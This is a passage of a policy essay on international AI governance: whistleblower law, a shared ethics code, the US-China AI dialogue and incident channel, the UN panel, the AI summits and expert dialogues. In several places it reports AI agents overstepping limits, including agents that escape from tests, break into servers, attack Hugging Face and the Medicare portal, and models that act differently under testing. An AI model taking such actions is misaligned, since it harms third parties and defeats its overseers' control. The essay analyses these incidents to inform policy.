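| Where she works | What the law lets her report | Does danger to Kenyans count? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risks, for some staff; suspected breaches of state or federal law | Only if it also breaches American law or is catastrophic |
| Germany | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, and some breaches of German law | Probably only if the same fault breaches one of these |
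| United Kingdom | Danger to anyone's health or safety, as well as breaches of the law | Yes |
| China | Violations of ethics rules | Possibly, but the ethics rules do not protect her from dismissal |

British whistleblowing law is the best model here. It covers failures "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", whichever country's law applies to them. An engineer in London could report the Swahili answers to her employer or to a suitable British regulator and still be protected. She would have to meet stricter conditions to be protected if she told anyone else, including a Kenyan official.

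The EU protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to an authority, or to the public if danger is imminent. But if a company did not offer its chatbot in Europe, there might be no breach of EU law to report.

Rules from China's Ministry of Science and Technology entitle anyone to report ethics violations to the organisation responsible or to the authorities, and the 2026 rules require clear channels for such reports. Neither text guarantees that people who report violations will keep their jobs. China's data security law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so sending the chatbot's logs abroad could be an offence.

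An employee who works abroad may have no protection at all. Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer for a Siemens company in China, said it had fired him for reporting suspected bribes. He sued in the United States, where Siemens shares were then listed. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the American law against retaliation did not apply when the employee, the employer and the events were all abroad. If an AI company has contractors in a dozen countries, most of them could also lack protection.

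Some employees speak out publicly instead. Many signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and Arab News' *Frankly Speaking* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". These were opinions about the whole industry, whereas the engineer in San Francisco has evidence that is much harder to publish because it consists of her employer's confidential test results.

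Governments could close most of this gap without a treaty. Each could copy the British clause on harm abroad and protect reports of serious danger even when no law has been broken. An office in the engineer's own country, perhaps the contact point for AI incidents, could then take the report, remove her name and warn Kenya. She would not have to decide which foreign official to trust. Companies would have good reason to worry about false alarms and leaked secrets, so the law could require her to have reasonable grounds and to hand over only what the office needs to confirm the danger.

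### A code written by rivals

Scientists from China and the United States have already written a shared code on the misuse of biology. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code for biologists to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Scholars at Tianjin University had drafted it, as Yin recounts on the university's website. Tianjin then revised the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The group consulted the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, and scientists from 21 countries took part.

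The drafters had existing models to work from. Besides the Chinese and Pakistani draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) names ethical guidelines for chemists and a 2005 biosecurity statement that more than 60 national academies had endorsed. The result was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles on matters such as training, research management and the publication of findings. InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) is dated 7 July 2021.

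China presented the guidelines in Geneva during a dispute with the United States over the origins of Covid-19, as Wang reported for the South China Morning Post. The drafters could still agree because they wrote about how scientists should behave in future and did not address the pandemic. Institutions could also adapt the text to their own rules, so nobody had to accept a foreign inspector.

Governments were slower to commit. China and Pakistan asked the treaty's members to endorse the guidelines at their conference in late 2022, but the conference appears to have ended without a formal endorsement. The guidelines have no penalties, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether they have prevented any misuse.

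AI experts could copy the method, with academies and universities drafting the text and keeping foreign ministries informed. It would be harder for them because the biologists could build on a treaty under which nearly every country had renounced biological weapons, and AI has no equivalent. Many of the people who would have to follow an AI code also work for competing companies, whose secrets are worth far more than a biologist's unpublished paper. A first version could therefore cover only dangers that no company or government wants, such as a model that helps to make a pathogen or an agent that escapes from a test. It should also include the duty to warn people in other countries.

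### Whose values, and do they do anything?

Critics say shared ethics codes export the values of a few rich countries. The guidelines Jobin and colleagues collected support this. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced any on its own. UNESCO concedes in the preamble to its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that poorer countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

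The charge is weaker against the Recommendation itself, and it would be odd to call that text an American export. Experts representing 102 member states negotiated it, and the United States attended only as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). Still, taking part does not guarantee influence, and a ministry with two specialists will struggle against one with twenty.

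China wants each government to adapt the principles. Its July 2026 plan for international AI ethics calls on countries to act in light of their "national conditions", as Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. This respects differences like those the Cantonese graders encountered when they judged answers by Canadian law, but it also lets a government describe censorship as a local form of ethics. The people affected are a better guide than their governments to which rules countries should share. Parents in Nairobi and San Francisco would both want to know that a chatbot had given the wrong dose, so a duty to warn them doesn't impose one country's culture on another, but rules on political or religious speech should stay national.

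The charge that shared ethics is empty is stronger. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a text that rejects mass surveillance, yet several of them practise it. Tee Wee Ang, who works on ethics at UNESCO, told Arab News that a text without legal force is more flexible, which matters because AI was changing so fast when governments adopted it. That is a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it doesn't explain why nobody checks whether governments keep the simple promises, which have not become outdated.

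A principle has some content if an outsider could catch someone breaking it. "Promote social justice" fails that test because almost any company can claim to do so. A ban on social scoring passes, as would a rule that an engineer's written warning must reach the affected country's health ministry within two days.

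## Using international dialogues

The Tianjin guidelines came out of an unofficial dialogue among scientists, in which experts talk without speaking for a government. In an official dialogue, participants represent their governments and can make commitments on their behalf, but they have to defend positions that an independent expert is free to drop.

Governments need a shared view of what is happening before they can write a rule. American and Chinese officials could compare their evidence on AI agents that escape from tests and see whether they share the same concern. They could also agree on what "loss of control" means, since an agent that has broken into a foreign server may still stop when its developer tells it to.

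Talks can also give officials someone to call. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link the next year.

Finally, talks let governments try out a promise before it becomes binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Officials could then see which frameworks were good. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 later required the developers they cover to have such frameworks.

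### Signs that a dialogue is working

Governments describe nearly all their talks as constructive, so the word tells an outsider very little. These signs are more useful:

- both sides publish the same text
- each side names an office that answers at any hour
- officials hold an exercise in which they use the contact
- a law, a budget or a company's practice changes afterwards
- the next meeting takes place when the participants said it would

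A text is the easiest of these to produce and proves the least, though critics can quote it if a government breaks its commitments. A contact is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Regular tests, such as the hourly messages that operators sent over the Washington–Moscow link, expose technical faults but cannot ensure that a minister will answer.

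A policy change is the most important outcome of a dialogue, but also the hardest to attribute to it, because the government may have been planning the change anyway.

### How the US-China dialogue began

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained its views on the risks and its own measures, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides published no joint text and did not hold a second round. Six months after the meeting, the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much the Geneva dialogue contributed.

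President Trump and President Xi announced new channels for consultation when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, described the promise of these channels as uncertain. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

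The talks took place between 20 and 23 September, as part of trade consultations in New York and Washington. China's commerce ministry counts them as the first session of the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their countries' chief trade negotiators, lead the dialogue.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the two men meet often and have direct access to their presidents, probably more than the diplomats who chaired the Geneva meeting had. But it also makes AI safety one item on a trade agenda that includes tariffs and soybeans. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.

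### Two texts, two names

Each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
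| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials probably negotiated one text and each government then inserted its own term. The White House also claims that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's short bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the new term.

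Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it implies that the technology is fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He calls all AI "super intelligence", but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. An official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might conclude that none had ever happened, so the two governments need to agree in writing on which systems the term covers.

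They also need to decide which incidents justify a call. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and nobody has said what kind of notification each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said in September that the mechanism was for national security incidents. He also wanted the two sides to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", and his examples in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* were uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. That scope is much narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident. A stolen model would probably qualify, but a chatbot that gives parents the wrong dose of a medicine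 would not. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would be harder to classify, because the agent was out of control but the damage seems to have been modest.

Both governments set limits from the start. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology while it was ahead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The US trade representative said that American export controls, China's main complaint about American AI policy, were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role.

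These limits leave room for warnings, but much less for the joint work on verification that IFP recommended.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

He and Bessent spoke again by video on 6 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), reports China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions but does not mention AI.

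Four days later, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Sharing test methods goes further than sharing warnings. Joint work between AI safety institutes suggests it is feasible, at least for questions that are not themselves dangerous.

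According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the countries "are establishing" a direct channel, which implies it was not yet open. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes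 the consultant George Chen, who thought results would be easier to show in farm trade than in AI or chips.

### Has the dialogue met again?

The November session had not yet taken place on 24 November, when the Chinese news site Caixin published Abiri's (2026) essay on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The essay's caption still gave November as the date. Only *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News, names a day, 27 November, which it says both sides had confirmed. Neither government appears to have announced that date or published an account of a meeting since.

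In the trade talks, by contrast, the new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture first met in Beijing later that month, and ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026) shows that the commerce ministry had issued a statement by 25 November. If the AI dialogue had taken place on 27 November, the ministry would probably have announced it. Officials may have met privately, since AI incidents are more sensitive than agricultural trade, or they may have missed their own deadline.

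There is no public sign that the incident channel works either. Neither government has named an office for it, announced a test or reported a message. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, and officials could settle such details there.

### An understanding that nobody wrote down

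The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which sounded like the meeting's most important result. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but sets no limits on military systems.

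Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's defence system that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first version but probably not the second.

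A written agreement on human control of military AI would have forced the United States and China to say whether one officer's approval of a whole operation is enough or whether someone has to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding may still be useful, because American negotiators can start from Bessent's words in the next round if Chinese officials do not contradict him. But it is one participant's account of a conversation until China confirms the agreement in writing.

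### What would the channel carry?

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, a former GovAI researcher, argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the United States and China do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need. They think this is a more basic problem that both governments have overlooked.

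Lee and Hedlin point out that the United States has no federal duty to report AI safety incidents. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord asks companies to find and fix safety problems but does not require them to tell a regulator. A new "Super Intelligence Force" is designing ways to report incidents to the government but cannot enforce them. Lee and Hedlin also consider CAISSI badly underfunded.

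The Chinese government has plenty of authority over its companies, but too few experts work in the agencies that hold that authority. According to Lee and Hedlin, at least four bodies share oversight of AI, including the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission, and China has no central institute like CAISI in the United States. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or its internal records. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

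Their proposals follow from this diagnosis:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Publish the government's framework for testing frontier models and make it binding, or pass a law such as the FRONTIER Act | Require internal safety teams, enough computing power and tests before release |
| Outside checks | Have an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors | Let technical bodies develop and validate the evaluations |
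| Reporting | Build an incident response system with legal force | Have the Cyberspace Administration set out how companies report |
| Open-weight models | Have the Super Intelligence Force study them | Consider sorting models into green, yellow and red groups before release |

The last idea, from the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, is to rate models green, yellow or red and release them accordingly. A company could publish a green model in full. It would release a yellow one in stages, or only through its own servers, while testers examined the weights, and it would hold back a red one until somebody had reviewed it. This would suit the talks well because both countries have companies that publish weights. Abiri likewise wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

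Lee and Hedlin are right about the gap, but the channel would probably carry more information than they suggest. Governments also learn about incidents from victims, the press and their own security services, and California can pass its reports to the federal government. Under China's four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents, which Lee and Hedlin do not discuss, the Chinese government may learn about a stolen model sooner than the US government would. That could become another problem, since China has less reason to share its warnings if it expects few in return.

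### An invented call from Beijing

Suppose that in 2027 an American company is testing AI agents and they attack a bank in Shanghai, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in Virginia. They cannot tell whether criminals, a company or the US military is responsible, so an official in Beijing uses the channel.

The duty officer in Washington calls the main AI companies. No federal law requires them to answer, and even a willing company may not know whether its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took nine days to conclude that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. On the first day, the officer could honestly say that the US government did not order the attack, does not yet know who did, and will call back at a fixed hour.

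Chinese officials might not believe this message, but it is still far better than silence, because they have to decide that day whether to treat the attack as an act of war, a crime or an accident. They are more likely to believe it if the same two offices have practised the call and earlier messages turned out to be true.

A reporting law would help once the company had identified its agents, because it would then have to tell the US government immediately instead of choosing when. On the first day, an up-to-date list of emergency contacts at the developers would help the duty officer more. The US government could compile that list now, without a law or a treaty.

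### The UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel

Most countries have no direct dialogue on AI with Washington or Beijing, but all of them can take part in discussions at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which deals with military uses.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they present the Dialogue with a summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The summary does not recommend policies. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

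The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Under its rules, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate a binding text. The co-chairs later consult governments on "common understandings", which feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. The Geneva meeting therefore produced a record of countries' views but no commitments. The panel had less than five months between its appointment and the meeting, which was too little time to assess AI thoroughly.

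A record of views can still be useful. If forty countries report that chatbots fail in their languages, developers will find it harder to dismiss the problem as local. But the Dialogue has no mandate to inspect models, and the United States, which has the most leading developers, voted against the panel that is supposed to inform the Dialogue. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

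The summits began as a meeting about the most dangerous models and have become much broader.

| Summit | Who supported the main text | What else came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China | The companies' safety frameworks and plans for the Network |
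| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | A foundation for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Company promises on usage data and on testing in more languages |

The number of supporters of the main text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but later texts contained less about severe risks. A declaration that 90 governments and organisations can accept has to leave out anything that any of them would refuse to sign. The Bletchley text was also vague, but it named specific dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

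Commitments made at one summit can lapse before the next. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the main Paris text contained no thresholds, and companies continued to set their own. The Paris hosts had changed the theme, and there was no permanent secretariat to follow up on the commitment.

The companies' side of the Seoul agreement did better. Several firms wrote their first safety frameworks because of the promise they made there, or at least soon after it. It also gave critics something to cite. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

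The New Delhi promises matter most for deployed AI. Participating companies said they would publish anonymous, aggregate statistics on how people use their models, and would improve how they test the models in different languages and settings. The statistics could give governments the data on exposure they lack when comparing rates of harm. For this to work, companies would need to use the same units and report by country, but they do not appear to have agreed to do either.

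### Unofficial talks and the path of one idea

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading scientists from China and Western countries together in private. Meetings have taken place near Oxford (October 2023), in Beijing (March 2024), in Venice (September 2024) and in Shanghai (July 2025), and participants publish a short statement after each one.

The participants in Beijing, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". About ten weeks later, the ministers' statement in Seoul listed a similar danger in similar words: "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

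The ministers' drafters may have taken the idea from the scientists, since both used the same phrase, but they could also have found it elsewhere. The testing organisation METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, had been writing about "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023. Bengio was already leading the international report that came out of Bletchley, so officials could also have heard the idea from him directly. The public record shows at most that the scientists helped make the phrase familiar. China, which hosted the scientists, did not sign the Seoul statement in which the idea appeared.

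The link to the incident channel is weaker. The scientists in Venice called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies, and two years later the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other. No published document connects the call to the agreement, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave both governments a more obvious reason to agree.

Other unofficial talks have closer ties to government. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (October 2026) reported on a discussion at Brookings of how to run the official dialogue. Former officials often take part in such meetings. Governments can learn from them which proposals the other side would reject, without making those proposals themselves.

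Agreement among experts at international dialogues can be misleading. People who worry about AI safety are more likely to attend a dialogue about it, and scientists in China have less freedom to contradict their government. A joint statement shows that some respected people in each country find the text acceptable, but either government may still reject it.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

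Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific summary to start from, and Bengio has chaired the report since then. About 100 experts contribute. The writers draft chapters from published research, and outside reviewers, including companies and civil society groups, comment on them. A panel with members nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN also advises. The nominees can object to a passage, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text.

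The member governments of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. That makes it hard for them to disown the summary later, but it also lets a few of them delay a sentence for hours. The International AI Safety Report is quicker to produce and more independent, but easier for governments to ignore. The United States supported the first full edition, in January 2025, but reportedly declined to back the second, in February 2026.

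Officials can use the report to settle questions about what published research shows. If they disagree about whether any model has behaved differently when it seemed to detect a test, they can look up the evidence and the doubts about it. Where experts disagree, the report explains how. It makes no recommendations, and it cannot determine how much risk Germany or Kenya should accept.

It also depends on what companies publish. Nobody could have used it to find out how often AI agents break into government websites, because the evidence was in the developers' logs. The second edition appeared four months before the Medicare intrusion and five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The team issues shorter updates between editions, which helps, but warnings that must arrive within hours have to be sent another way.

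US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to agree on the leading dangers of AI. Experts from both countries have already contributed to a list of dangers, which could save the two governments time. Officials could mark the dangers that worry both sides and debate only the rest.

### Which talks have achieved something?

| | Shared text | Emergency contact | Exercise | Change in policy afterwards |
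|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two versions with different terms | Agreed, with no sign that it is open | None announced | None shown |
| UN Global Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | None | None | Too early to tell |
| AI summits | Four declarations with different supporters | None | None, but the Network runs joint tests | Company safety frameworks, later a legal duty for some |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Experts' statements | None | None | Possible influence on the Seoul text |

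The summits have the best record so far. Their most useful results came from side agreements, such as the companies' promises and the plans for the Network, much more than from the leaders' declarations. The US-China dialogue has produced less than its publicity suggests, but it could quickly overtake the summits, because a single working contact between the two governments would help more in an emergency than all four declarations.

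### Delay, cover and absent countries

Talks can substitute for action. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says he thinks the three summits between Trump and Xi in 2026 served China's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The article also notes that Trump has few concrete gains to show in public.

Talks delay action only if governments would have acted sooner without them. The Trump administration opposed strict federal rules on AI before the dialogue began, so the dialogue has probably not delayed any. The Seoul thresholds are a better example of delay, because governments that might have set their own had a reason to wait for Paris. Lee and Hedlin's proposals avoid this problem, since each government could carry out its half without the other's consent. A government that says it must wait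 for the next round of talks before requiring companies to report incidents should explain why.

The criticism that talks help governments and companies excuse inaction is harder to answer. A minister who signs a declaration looks responsible whatever the government does at home, and a company can point to its voluntary promises when lawmakers propose binding rules. Secrecy makes this easier. The US-China dialogue could reduce suspicion by publishing a few facts after each session that reveal nothing about any model, such as the date, the topics, whether the channel passed its latest test and when the next meeting will be.

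Most countries are absent from the most important talks on AI governance. In 2024, a UN advisory body compared seven major international initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all. Including every country would not necessarily serve the absent ones better, because 193 governments probably cannot set up an emergency line in a month, as two can. But if American and Chinese officials warned only each other about a faulty model, Kenyan hospitals using it could remain in danger.

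The two governments could fix much of this by adding one sentence to their agreement. It would require whoever receives a warning about a product in use elsewhere to tell the other affected countries the product's name and any temporary protection within a day, unless the sender gave a security reason to wait. One route could be Singapore's proposed pilot for sharing incident reports. Neither government would have to reveal how it learned of the fault.
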